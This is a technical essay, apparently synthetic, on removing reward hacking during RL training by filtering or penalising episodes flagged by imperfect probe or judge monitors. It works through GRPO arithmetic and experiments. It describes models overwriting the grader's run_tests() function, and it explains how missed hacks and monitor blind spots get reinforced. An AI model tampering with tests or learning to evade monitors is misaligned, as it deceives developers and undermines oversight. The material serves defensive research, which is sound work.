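# Filtering flagged episodes versus penalising them: removing unwanted behaviour from training with an imperfect monitor

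## How unwanted behaviour is learned in training, and what a monitor can see

Filtering and penalising are two ways to keep a language model from learning unwanted behaviour. Both rely on a monitor, a classifier that checks each of the model's attempts at a task during training and flags those that seem to contain the behaviour. Filtering drops the flagged attempts, so the model learns nothing from them, while penalising lowers their reward, so training pushes the model away from them. Monitors miss some unwanted behaviour and flag some harmless attempts, and the choice between the two methods depends a good deal on what kind of mistakes the monitor makes.

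Most of the research concerns reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the developer did not intend. A coding model may overwrite the tests that grade its programs, and a chat model may become sycophantic, agreeing with users even when they are wrong, because agreement scored well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces such cases to training on a simplified score, which developers use because they cannot write down everything they want from an answer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that are worse by the standard the developer had in mind.

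### How reward changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution that its parameters determine, so repeated attempts at the same prompt usually produce different answers. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The developer supplies a prompt, the model makes one complete attempt at the task, called an episode (also a rollout or trajectory), and a scoring procedure such as a set of unit tests gives the attempt a numerical reward. An update then changes the parameters slightly to make the tokens of high-reward episodes more probable and those of low-reward episodes less probable, and the model goes on to the next batch of prompts.

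Training makes whatever earns reward more common. An answer that scores well appears more often in later batches, where it scores well again and is reinforced further. The update depends only on the score, so training reinforces a trick and a real solution equally if they score the same.

Many of the experiments in this field use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer with the rest of its group. The comparison gives the answer's advantage:

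$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_k)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $k$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update, and its size sets the strength. *COPO* (2025), a paper that modifies the algorithm, explains that answers above the group average become more likely and answers below it less likely. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so the update treats the line that cheated the same as the sensible lines around it. GRPO also includes KL regularisation, which keeps the model close to a reference model, and a limit on how far one update can move the model.

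Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare high-scoring behaviour more weight. If fifteen of sixteen answers score 0.5 and one scores 3.5, the mean is about 0.69. The high scorer has an advantage a little under 4, and each of the others has about −0.25. If eight answers score 3.5 and eight score 0.5, the advantages are +1 and −1. A lone success therefore moves the model much further than one of eight successes does. One variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. This reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, since the lone success would still have an advantage of about 2.8, compared with 1.5 for each of the eight. If all sixteen answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens mostly on tasks that are very easy or very hard for the model.

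In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the developer prepares a fixed set of prompts and answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The model is trained to imitate every example, and none has a negative advantage. Because the dataset doesn't change as the model does, the developer can search it once and delete the bad examples before training starts. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that it trains on the model's own fresh outputs, so by step 300 a monitor may have to classify kinds of answers that nobody had seen at step 0. Developers often use both kinds of training on one model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained in alternating stages of supervised fine-tuning and GRPO.

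### A coding task with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, study a coding environment small enough to follow from start to finish. They train Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, on 992 medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. In the 2026 version, an answer earns 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes all the unit tests, so a full solution earns 3.5. Each update uses sixteen answers to each of sixteen prompts, for a total of 256 episodes.

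The loophole is that an answer can replace the grader's run_tests() function with its own definition, so the real tests never run. The prompt mentions that the grader will call run_tests(), but not that the model may write that function itself. A developer could plausibly create this loophole by loading the tests first and then running the model's code in the same namespace.

The model overwrote the tests in many ways. Some answers define a test function that returns without checking anything. Others check a few hardcoded cases, print the results without comparing them to the right values, or write wrong tests that match the model's wrong solution. Wong and colleagues count an answer as a reward hack only if it passes its own version of the tests and fails the real ones. They separately categorise answers that overwrite the tests but also solve the problem, and answers that overwrite the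 tests but fail even their own version.

Before training, the model almost never does any of this. In the 2025 runs, which used an earlier version of the environment, the untrained model hacked the tests or tried to in 0.09% of its answers, about one in 1,100. At 256 episodes a step, that is one every four or five steps, and some of those attempts would have failed and earned nothing extra. The model still discovered the loophole in every run without a monitor, within about 80 to 100 steps, or some 20,000 to 25,000 episodes. After 200 steps it hacked about 79% of the evaluation problems. In another 14% of cases it solved the problem and redefined the test function anyway, so it tampered with the tests in roughly 93% of its answers. The same model, trained on the same problems without the loophole, stayed near 0%. The evaluation also used other names for the test function, so the model had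 learned something more general than typing run_tests.

The 2026 experiments were larger, with ten runs of 400 steps each, and all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems ended in reward hacking. (The criterion is that hacks outnumber correct answers, or that the answers have degenerated into near-total failure.)

Around the time hacking broke out, the model solved about 35% of problems, so an honest attempt scored 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55 on average, while a working hack scored 3.5 every time. Training reinforces hacking most strongly on problems the model cannot solve at all. If all sixteen attempts at such a problem are honest failures, each scores 0.5 and the model learns nothing from them. But if one of the sixteen is a working hack, it gets the advantage of nearly 4 from the example above.

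If that is right, easier problems should slow the process down, and they did. Wong and colleagues repeated the training on an easier set, where the untrained model's solve rate was 49% instead of 20%. Fewer of the unmonitored runs hacked, though 60% still did, and hacking appeared about 70 steps later on average. Wong and colleagues favour the explanation that easier problems give the model more correct answers to learn from, but the experiment does not isolate this effect.

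### Monitors and their errors

A monitor can be a simple rule, such as one that flags any answer containing a definition of run_tests(). But a developer who knows a loophole well enough to write such a rule could usually close the loophole instead. The more interesting monitors have to detect misbehaviour that nobody specified in advance.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For the coding task, Wong and colleagues trained their main probe on examples of deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance unrelated to LeetCode. A judge is a language model that reads the answer. They gave their usual judge, the much larger Qwen3 235B, a description of the grading process and a general account of reward hacking, but did not mention the loophole. It returned a score from 0 to 10. Probes and judges both produce a score, so the developer must choose the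 score above which an episode is flagged.

Three numbers describe how well a monitor does. Recall is the share of episodes with the unwanted behaviour that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent episodes that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all episodes that it classifies correctly. Take an invented batch of 10,000 episodes, of which 100 contain a hack:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
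|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with the hack | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Innocent episodes | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is 30 out of 100, or 30%. The false positive rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Accuracy is (30 + 9,801) / 10,000, or 98.3%. Accuracy is high even though the monitor misses seven hacks in ten, because innocent episodes make up nearly the whole batch. A monitor that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99%. Only 30 of the 129 flagged episodes contain a hack.

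If the model then trains until 79% of its episodes contain the hack, and the monitor keeps the same recall and false positive rate, the monitor's accuracy falls to about 44%. It falls only because the mixture of episodes has changed. An accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing how common the behaviour was in the test set, so recall and the false positive rate are better measures of a monitor.

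The threshold trades one against the other. Wong and colleagues tested the deception probe on coding answers at three settings:

| Probe threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 67% |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 76% |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 70% |

The thresholds were chosen to give false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the probe's own validation data. On coding answers, the actual rates were about 1%, almost 10% and about 40%. A probe calibrated on one kind of text may therefore behave quite differently than intended on another.

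The judges did better on this task. Qwen3 235B caught 67% of the hacks with a false positive rate of 3.5%, and Kimi K2.5, another large open-weight model, caught 87% at 4.7%. But detection rates on one behaviour do not predict those on another. Another environment in the same paper is a medical chat task whose reward gives half marks for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Qwen3 235B caught only 14% of the sycophantic answers there, though its accuracy was still 65% because most of the test answers were not sycophantic.

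### How reliable language-model monitors are

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare 22 language models as monitors on a broader set of misbehaviour. Their benchmark has 3,010 answers in pairs, with one misbehaving and one benign answer to the same request. The cases fall into three categories: safety violations (such as insecure code), sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming (reward hacking and related behaviour). They report a miss rate (one minus recall) and a false alarm rate (the false positive rate).

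Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates, so the monitors differ partly in how readily they flag. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because a few models, including GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, balanced misses and false alarms better than most.

The same trade-off appears within a single model when the prompt changes. Yang and colleagues asked each monitor either for a plain yes or no, or for a verdict with quotations from the answer as evidence:

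| Monitor | Misses, plain verdict | False alarms, plain verdict | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |

Asking for evidence lowered the miss rate in all four monitors but raised false alarms in three of them, by more than half for Gemini. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, improved slightly on both measures. The paper suggests that a monitor told to find evidence tends to read too much into innocent text.

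These false alarm rates are high for use in training. At its rate of 36%, Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag about 92 of the 256 episodes in a batch with no unwanted behaviour.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. With the plain verdict, DeepSeek-V3 missed 33% of the sycophancy cases and falsely flagged 21% of their benign counterparts. On specification gaming it missed only 10%, but falsely flagged 65% of the benign answers. Fine-tuning can also give a monitor a blind spot, a recognisable kind of misbehaviour that it rarely flags. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct to spot insecure code, its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%.

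A developer may be able to do better than this, because the benchmark mostly covers models that cost under $10 per million output tokens, and much stronger ones are now available. Price is still a constraint, though, because a judge has to read every episode, and a 400-step run of the coding task produces 102,400 of them. The benchmark's monitors also gave yes-or-no verdicts with no threshold to adjust, whereas Wong and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from the task itself. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 36% and 3.5%. But the benchmark's sycophancy and gaming cases come from planted cues, such as a line in the prompt asserting a wrong answer. Hacks that a model discovers in training may look quite different and could be harder to spot.

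A monitor's flags affect training only if the developer acts on them, by either filtering or penalising the flagged episodes. Filtering drops a flagged episode, so it contributes nothing to the update. A penalty keeps the episode in the batch but subtracts from its reward, which lowers its advantage and can cause the update to make that episode less likely.

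## What each method does to a training update

GRPO turns a group of answers into an update by weighting each answer with its advantage. Leaving aside the KL term and the limit on how far one update can go, the change in the model's parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that answer more likely. (The limit has no effect when the update starts from the same model that produced the answers, and *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) leaves it out of the analysis on those grounds.)

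Filtering and penalties both work by changing $A_i$. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the monitor flags answer $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. A filter gives flagged answers no weight and compares the others only among themselves:

$$A_i^{\text{filter}} = \begin{cases} r_i - \text{mean}(r_j : f_j = 0) & \text{if } f_i = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } f_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

A penalty of size $\lambda$ lowers the reward of flagged answers and then computes the advantage as usual:

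$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda f_i, \qquad A_i^{\text{penalty}} = r_i' - \text{mean}(r_1', \ldots, r_k')$$

Both formulas omit the division by the standard deviation. Dividing changes the size of the advantages but not their signs, which depend only on the numerator, as *GDEPO* (2026) notes.

In practice, a filtered episode may still have a small effect. Wong and colleagues set the episode's reward-driven term to zero but keep its KL term, so that filtered runs have as much KL regularisation as the others. For a flagged hack, the KL term pulls the model very weakly back towards the reference model, which almost never hacks.

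### One group of eight answers

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a coding problem. Two are correct, three are hacks and three are failures. The correct answers and the hacks earn a reward of 3, and the failures earn 0. (The coding task also pays 0.5 for code that compiles, but subtracting the average cancels any amount that every answer earns.)

Without a monitor, the average reward is 15/8, or 1.875. Each hack has an advantage of +1.125, the same as each correct answer, and each failure has −1.875.

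A filter that catches all three hacks leaves five answers with an average reward of 1.2. The correct answers get +1.8, the failures get −1.2, and the hacks get 0. A penalty of 3 that catches all three hacks reduces their rewards to 0 and the group average to 0.75. The correct answers then get +2.25, and the hacks and failures all get −0.75. The penalty favours correct answers more than the filter does because the caught hacks stay in the group and their rewards of 0 lower the average.

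If the monitor misses one of the three hacks, the filter leaves six answers with an average of 1.5, so the missed hack gets +1.5. Under the penalty, the average is 1.125, so the missed hack gets +1.875 and each of the two caught hacks gets −1.125.

| | Correct answer | Caught hack | Missed hack | Failure | Three hacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | +1.125 | – | +1.125 | −1.875 | +3.375 |
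| Filter, all caught | +1.8 | 0 | – | −1.2 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3, all caught | +2.25 | −0.75 | – | −0.75 | −2.25 |
| Filter, one missed | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Penalty of 3, one missed | +1.875 | −1.125 | +1.875 | −1.125 | −0.375 |

The effect on the model depends on how similar the three hacks are. All answers come from the same parameters, so an update that makes one answer less likely also makes similar answers less likely. Suppose each hack defines a test function that returns without checking anything, and the monitor happened to miss one of them. The three advantages then roughly add together. Under the penalty they total −0.375, so hacking becomes slightly less common despite the missed hack. Under the filter they total +1.5, so hacking becomes more common, though more slowly than without a monitor.

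But suppose the missed hack is recognisably different from the two caught ones. For example, it might print some results under a reassuring label, while the caught hacks return immediately. The model can learn these as separate behaviours, so the sum of the three advantages is no longer very informative. The missed kind gets an advantage of +1.875 under the penalty and +1.5 under the filter, so the penalty reinforces it more, while also making the caught kind less likely.

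Under either method, the missed hack gets a higher advantage than the +1.125 it would have had with no monitor, because catching the other hacks lowers the average reward. It also gets the same advantage as a correct answer, since both get the same reward.

The number of hacks the monitor can miss before a penalty stops working depends on the size of the penalty and on how often honest attempts succeed. In this group, if the monitor misses two of the three hacks, their total is already +1.5 under the penalty, compared with about +2.6 under the filter.

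The two methods also treat false flags differently. Suppose the monitor catches all three hacks but also flags one of the two correct answers. The filter gives that answer an advantage of 0, so the model only loses a chance to learn from it. The penalty lowers its reward to 0 and its advantage to −0.375, so the update makes a correct solution less likely. *GDEPO* shows more generally that a correct answer can have a negative advantage when the reward includes anything besides correctness.

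The two methods differ most when nearly the whole group consists of hacks. If a group has seven hacks and one correct answer, and the monitor catches every hack, the filter leaves only the correct answer. Its reward then equals the average, so its advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. The penalty is clearly better in this case because it gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.625.

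If all eight answers are hacks and the monitor misses one, the filter again leaves a single answer with an advantage of 0. The penalty gives the missed hack an advantage of +2.625 and each of the others −0.375. These sum to zero, so the update does not push against hacking overall, but it pushes strongly towards whatever distinguishes the missed hack from the rest. A penalty can reduce hacking only if the group also contains a better answer.

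### When to compute the average

A developer could also compute the average over all eight answers before dropping the flagged ones. In the example with three caught hacks, the correct answers would keep their advantage of +1.125 and the failures their −1.875. The five remaining advantages would add up to −3.375, an average of −0.675. If the filter drops the hacks first, the remaining advantages add up to zero.

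Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) faced this choice with a related method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Flagged episodes update only a removable part of the model, so for the rest of the model they are in effect filtered out. These episodes tend to have high rewards, since training would not reinforce the behaviour otherwise. Including them in the average reward therefore leaves the unflagged episodes with a negative average advantage. Ward and colleagues found that this made the rest of the model less stable, so they average rewards over unflagged episodes only, but still compute the standard deviation from the whole group.

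They say the change improves training dynamics without altering what the model learns in expectation, because the expected policy gradient doesn't depend on the baseline. But that result holds only if every sampled answer contributes to the update, and a filter drops some of them. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so an update that makes unflagged answers less likely on average must make flagged ones more likely. If the baseline is the average over the whole group, filtering would therefore still increase hacking, even if the monitor caught every hack.

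In a very simple model, training can change only the odds of hacking versus not hacking. If three of eight answers are hacks, an update that drops them but keeps the old average retains three eighths of the original push towards hacking, rising to seven eighths if seven are hacks. If the filter drops the hacks before the average is calculated, this push is zero.

A penalty should also come before the averaging. If the developer subtracted 3 from the hacks' advantages instead of their rewards, each hack would get −1.875, but the correct answers would stay at +1.125, half what they get when the penalty comes first. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, apply their penalties before normalisation so that the group's average and standard deviation reflect the reduced rewards.

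Even with the right average, a filter reduces the amount of data in each update. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post, Wong, Engels and Nanda describe a run in which a probe came to flag more than half of all episodes. The few hacks it missed then had a large influence on each update, because correct answers were rare and most other remaining answers had low rewards. They call this over-screening and warn that hacking can break out within a few steps even while the monitor's accuracy remains high, though they saw such failures in only one or two runs.

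The optimiser probably adds to the problem. Adam, the standard choice, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. Ward and colleagues had to modify it because it would have cancelled the differences in gradient size that their method creates. Similarly, if a filter drops most episodes for many steps in a row, Adam will gradually scale the smaller gradients back up, so the step size recovers even though each step depends on fewer episodes.

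### Fixed, proportional and multiplicative penalties

The example uses Wong and colleagues' default penalty, which is fixed at 3, the same size as the reward for a correct solution. They also tried penalties of 1.5 and 6.

Too large a penalty can make wrong answers more likely. With a penalty of 6, the three caught hacks in the group of eight have a reward of −3 each, and the group average falls to −0.375. The hacks get −2.625, but the three failures now get +0.375, so the update reinforces them because they scored better than the penalised hacks. Any penalty above 5 has the same effect in this group. *CoRPO* (2025) describes the general problem that GRPO reinforces a failed answer whenever it scores above the group average. The paper is about hard tasks where most answers fail, but a heavy penalty causes the same problem.

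A proportional penalty uses the monitor's score directly instead of a yes-or-no flag. If $s_i$ is a score between 0 and 1, the reward becomes

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda s_i$$

Wong and colleagues call this a progressive penalty. Their judge's threshold for flagging was well below the middle of its scale, so they rescaled its scores to put the threshold at 0.5.

A proportional penalty avoids a sharp cutoff, and an answer with a low monitor score loses only a little reward. But nearly every answer loses something, so the monitor's score affects even groups that contain no hacks. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are honest failures, four with a probe score of 0.05 and four with 0.25. A fixed penalty with a threshold of 0.48 would leave all the rewards at 0, and the model would learn nothing. A proportional penalty with $\lambda = 3$ would lower the rewards to −0.15 for the first four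 and −0.75 for the other four.

Dividing by the standard deviation then makes this small difference large. The two sets of failures get advantages of +1 and −1, just as four correct and four incorrect answers would. On problems that the model can't solve, a proportional penalty therefore trains it only to lower the monitor's score. Some of Wong and colleagues' runs ended in useless answers that the monitor did not flag, most often under large proportional penalties.

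Wu and Tang compare a penalty that subtracts an amount with one that removes a share of the reward. Their coding task is very similar to Wong and colleagues', with the same rewards. As a monitor they use a direction in the model's internal activations, which they found by comparing pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair describes gaming a measure, and the other describes doing the job properly. Each answer gets a score $z_i$ that says how many standard deviations it lies above or below its group's average along this direction. The two penalties are

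$$\text{additive:} \quad r_i' = r_i - \alpha \max(z_i, 0)$$

$$\text{multiplicative:} \quad r_i' = r_i \, \bigl(1 - \alpha \, \sigma(z_i)\bigr) \ \text{ if } z_i > 0, \text{ otherwise } r_i' = r_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at $z_i = 0$ towards 1. Both forms affect only answers with above-average scores. If answers with low scores received a bonus, Wu and Tang reason, the model might learn to suppress the score.

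With $\alpha = 2$, the multiplicative form reduced hacking much more in all four models:

| Model | Hack rate, no penalty | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 47.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 47.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 44.0% | 16.0% |

Wu and Tang's explanation is that the multiplicative penalty falls mainly on answers with high rewards, including the hacks that drive the problem. An additive penalty takes as much from an answer that earned almost nothing as from a high-reward answer with the same score, and it increasingly harms legitimate answers as $\alpha$ grows. The two forms do differ in this way, but the same $\alpha$ also produces penalties of very different sizes. For a hack with a reward of 3.5 and a score of $z = 1$, the additive penalty lowers the reward to 1.5 and the multiplicative penalty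 lowers it to about −1.6. An honest failure earns 0.5, so at this setting a typical hack still earned more than an honest failure under the additive penalty but not under the multiplicative one.

The effect of changing $\alpha$ fits this explanation. With $\alpha = 1$, the multiplicative penalty would lower the same hack's reward only to about 0.94, and Phi-4-mini hacked 84% of the time. With $\alpha = 2$, every answer with an above-average score has its reward cut to zero or below, and the hack rate fell to 24.9%.

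The additive form is also weak because $z$ measures an answer only against its own group. Suppose the hacks' scores are clearly separate from the rest. If half the answers in a group are hacks, each hack has a $z$ of about 1, but if 80% are hacks, each has a $z$ of only about 0.5. The additive penalty on each hack therefore shrinks as hacking becomes more common.

The formulas also penalise some answers in groups without any hacks, since some scores will always lie above the average. This did little damage when Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini without the loophole. The model solved 15.0% of the test problems with the multiplicative penalty and 12.7% with the additive one, compared with 15.2% without a penalty. Wu and Tang regard these differences as within sampling variance.

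Another common variant gives a flagged episode a reward of zero. This is a penalty because the episode stays in the group and counts towards the average, though people often call it filtering. In the group of eight, it has the same effect as subtracting 3 from each hack, so a flagged hack gets −0.75 instead of 0. The two differ if the monitor flags a failure by mistake. Setting the failure's reward to zero changes nothing because it was already zero, whereas subtracting 3 pushes the model away from that answer much more strongly than from the other failures.

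Developers can also limit the correction to successful episodes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) does this for agents that fix software bugs. An agent's final patch may pass the tests even though it found the answer through a shortcut instead of debugging the code. A language model, Qwen-Turbo, checks the whole episode for suspicious ways of getting information, and training corrects the reward if the success appears to depend on one. This method is a penalty because it changes the reward instead of dropping the episode.

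### The same choice in supervised training

In supervised fine-tuning, every example in effect has a weight of +1, and filtering the dataset sets the weight of flagged examples to 0. There is no group average, so a missed hack keeps its weight of +1 no matter how many others the filter removes. In GRPO, removing the other hacks raised the missed hack's advantage from +1.125 to +1.5.

A filter with low recall changes the dataset very little, though. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded episodes of stronger models working on programming tasks in a command-line environment. Half of the episodes contained reward hacking. To imitate a monitor with 20% recall and no false flags, they flagged a random fifth of the hacking episodes, or 10% of the dataset. Filtering these out lowers the share of episodes with hacking only from 50% to about 44%.

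In supervised training, the counterpart of a penalty is a negative weight. The training procedure multiplies the gradient of each flagged example by a negative number, so the update makes that example less likely. This is called gradient ascent because it increases the loss on those examples. Ward and colleagues tried multipliers from −1 to −4 and reported the best result.

With a weight of −4, the arithmetic is similar to that of the group with one missed hack. Labelled hacks make up 10% of the dataset and unlabelled hacks 40%. If every episode counts equally and the two sets are alike, a weight of −4 on the labelled hacks exactly cancels the weight of +1 on the unlabelled ones. The two sets were alike in this experiment because the labels were assigned at random.

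Ward and colleagues tested the models on 99 new tasks with exploitable graders, without asking for hacks. After gradient ascent, the model hacked on fewer than about 5% of them. Only filtering out the labelled fifth and doing nothing did not bring the rate below this level. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain, but the gap between filtering and gradient ascent is what one would expect when caught and missed hacks are alike.

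Negative weights can keep pushing down the probability of flagged examples that are already unlikely, a risk that penalties in reinforcement learning mostly avoid. A penalty has less effect as hacking becomes rare, because the model produces fewer hacks for the monitor to flag. A supervised dataset contains the same flagged examples on every pass, and Ward and colleagues made five passes. Each pass lowers their probability further, and the objective has no built-in stopping point because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit.

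## When the monitor's mistakes are random

A monitor makes a random error when its mistake doesn't depend on anything in the episode. For example, it might miss one hack in ten, with no pattern to which one. The model can't learn to produce such errors, because nothing it writes makes them more likely. Recall and the false positive rate therefore stay fixed throughout training, so a developer can work out beforehand whether a penalty or a filter should be enough. Real monitors rarely make only random errors, so Wong and colleagues simulate one that does by randomly flipping a fixed share of the true labels of their coding episodes.

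### The break-even condition

Suppose a working hack and a correct solution both earn a reward of $R$, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from every flagged episode. Write $t$ for recall (the true positive rate) and $f$ for the false positive rate. The average rewards are then

$$\text{hack: } R - t\lambda, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } pR - f\lambda$$

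Hacking is the losing choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

$$(t - f)\,\lambda > R\,(1 - p)$$

The right-hand side is hacking's average reward advantage before penalties, because a hack earns $R$ every time and an honest attempt earns it only a share $p$ of the time. The left-hand side is the extra penalty that a hack incurs on average compared with an honest attempt. The monitor's accuracy doesn't appear in either side, only its recall minus its false positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's index.

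In the coding task, $R$ and the default $\lambda$ are both 3, and $p$ is about 0.35 when hacking breaks out, so the gap must exceed 0.65. (Hacks and honest attempts both earn the 0.5 for code that compiles, so it cancels.) Flipping 10% of the labels gives a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, so its gap is 0.8, which is large enough. Wong and colleagues calculate that a hack then earns 0.8 on average, including the 0.5, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25. With 30% of labels flipped, the gap is only 0.4. By the same calculation, a hack earns 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65, so hacking still earns more. With half the labels flipped, the flags contain no information, so no penalty can help, however large.

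Doubling the penalty to 6 halves the required gap to 0.325, and the 70% monitor passes. Raising the solve rate helps too, though less. At $p$ = 0.49 the default penalty needs a gap of 0.51, which is still out of reach for the 70% monitor. The condition can also be turned round to give the lowest solve rate at which hacking loses:

| Accuracy of simulated monitor | Gap | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 |
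|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | above 50% | above 0% | always loses |
| 90% | 0.8 | above 60% | above 20% | always loses |
| 70% | 0.4 | above 80% | above 60% | above 20% |
| 50% | 0 | never loses | never loses | never loses |

A penalty of 1.5 can't make hacking unprofitable at a solve rate of 35%, even with perfect labels. This fits Wong and colleagues' runs with real monitors, where penalties of that size did not reduce hacking. The model didn't need to evade the monitor, because hacking could still be profitable after the penalty.

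GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so whether it favours hacking depends on the solve rate for each problem, and 35% is only an average. With the 90% monitor and a penalty of 3, on a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.2 and a hack earns 0.8. A model that could tell hard problems from easy ones might learn to hack only the hard ones. If it can't tell them apart, the updates from different problems partly cancel, and whether hacking increases or decreases depends on the mix of problems in the training set.

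The penalty has to exceed $R/(t-f)$ for hacking to have a lower expected reward than not hacking on every problem, including the impossible ones. This threshold is 3.75 for the 90% monitor and 7.5 for the 70% monitor.

### A run in which the penalty was too small

*Steering RL Training* describes a run that failed in this way, using a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy and a penalty of 3. At around step 50, the monitor missed a few hacks, and the average reward for hacks rose above the average for all episodes. By about step 100, hacks made up around 20% of the batch, or about 50 episodes, and their average reward had settled near the expected 0.8. Most wrong answers received only 0.5, so hacking spread even though the monitor still caught about nine hacks in ten.

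The post calls this an insufficient penalty. A caught hack earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure, so on a problem where every other answer failed, it scored no worse than the rest. A missed hack earned 3.5. The post suggests a penalty of 4, which would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.10. This penalty is just above the 3.75 that the break-even condition requires, so the two calculations agree. The post also warns that a larger penalty does more damage whenever the monitor flags an innocent answer.

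*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to compare hacks with the average. It analyses policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, and shows that an output raises its own probability only while its reward is above the model's current average. The size of the effect is proportional to the output's current probability. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler model than a transformer, and it allows similar outputs to raise or lower each other's probability. The result supports the reasoning about penalties but can't be used to predict when a particular run will fail.

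### Why a filter only slows hacking down

We can compare the methods directly in a simplified case where the model either hacks or tries honestly. Let $h$ be the share of its episodes that are hacks. The sum of the hacks' advantages, divided by the number of episodes, measures how strongly an update pushes towards hacking, like the "three hacks together" column in the earlier group of eight answers.

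Without a monitor, each hack beats the average by $(1-h)R(1-p)$, so the push is $h(1-h)R(1-p)$. A penalty changes the difference in average reward between the two choices:

$$\text{push with penalty} = h(1-h)\,\bigl[R(1-p) - (t-f)\lambda\bigr]$$

The bracket turns negative exactly when the break-even condition holds, and from then on updates make hacking rarer.

A filter first drops the flagged episodes. The share of all episodes that survives is

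$$s = h(1-t) + (1-h)(1-f)$$

Surviving hacks make up $h(1-t)$ of the original batch. Each one beats the survivors' average by $R(1-p)$ times the honest share of the survivors, which is $(1-h)(1-f)/s$. Multiplying these gives

$$\text{push with filter} = h(1-h)\,R(1-p) \times \frac{(1-t)(1-f)}{s}$$

While hacks are rare, $s$ is close to $1-f$, so the fraction is close to $1-t$. A filter with 90% recall therefore slows the early growth of hacking about tenfold, and its false positive rate hardly affects this slowdown. But the fraction is positive for any recall below 1, and the filter never pushes the model away from hacking, so with enough steps hacking should still take over.

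The filter also becomes less effective as hacking spreads. With the 90% monitor, the fraction is about 0.10 when 1% of episodes are hacks, 0.18 when 50% are, and 0.5 when 90% are. At that point the filter drops most of the batch, and missed hacks make up a large part of what remains, which is how over-screening happens.

*Steering RL Training* illustrates over-screening with a probe run in which hacks eventually made up the vast majority of each update. The post also describes a judge that flagged nearly every episode as the answers grew beyond 1,000 tokens, and almost all the episodes left were hacks. Neither monitor's errors were random, so these runs are evidence of what happens once a filter drops too many episodes, but not that random errors alone would make it drop that many.

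Without a monitor, hacking took some 80 to 100 steps to emerge. If a filter only slows this down, the model predicts that 90% recall would delay hacking until about step 800 to 1,000, and 70% recall until about step 270 to 330. These estimates are crude because part of the original delay is the time needed to find a working hack, and because the learning rate falls during training. Still, a run of 200 steps can't show whether a filter prevents hacking or only postpones it.

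### Experiments with simulated monitors

*Steering RL Training* used 200-step runs, with three seeds for each combination of method and monitor. When the monitor's accuracy was lowered to 90% and 70%, penalties reduced hacking more than filtering did but also harmed coding performance more.

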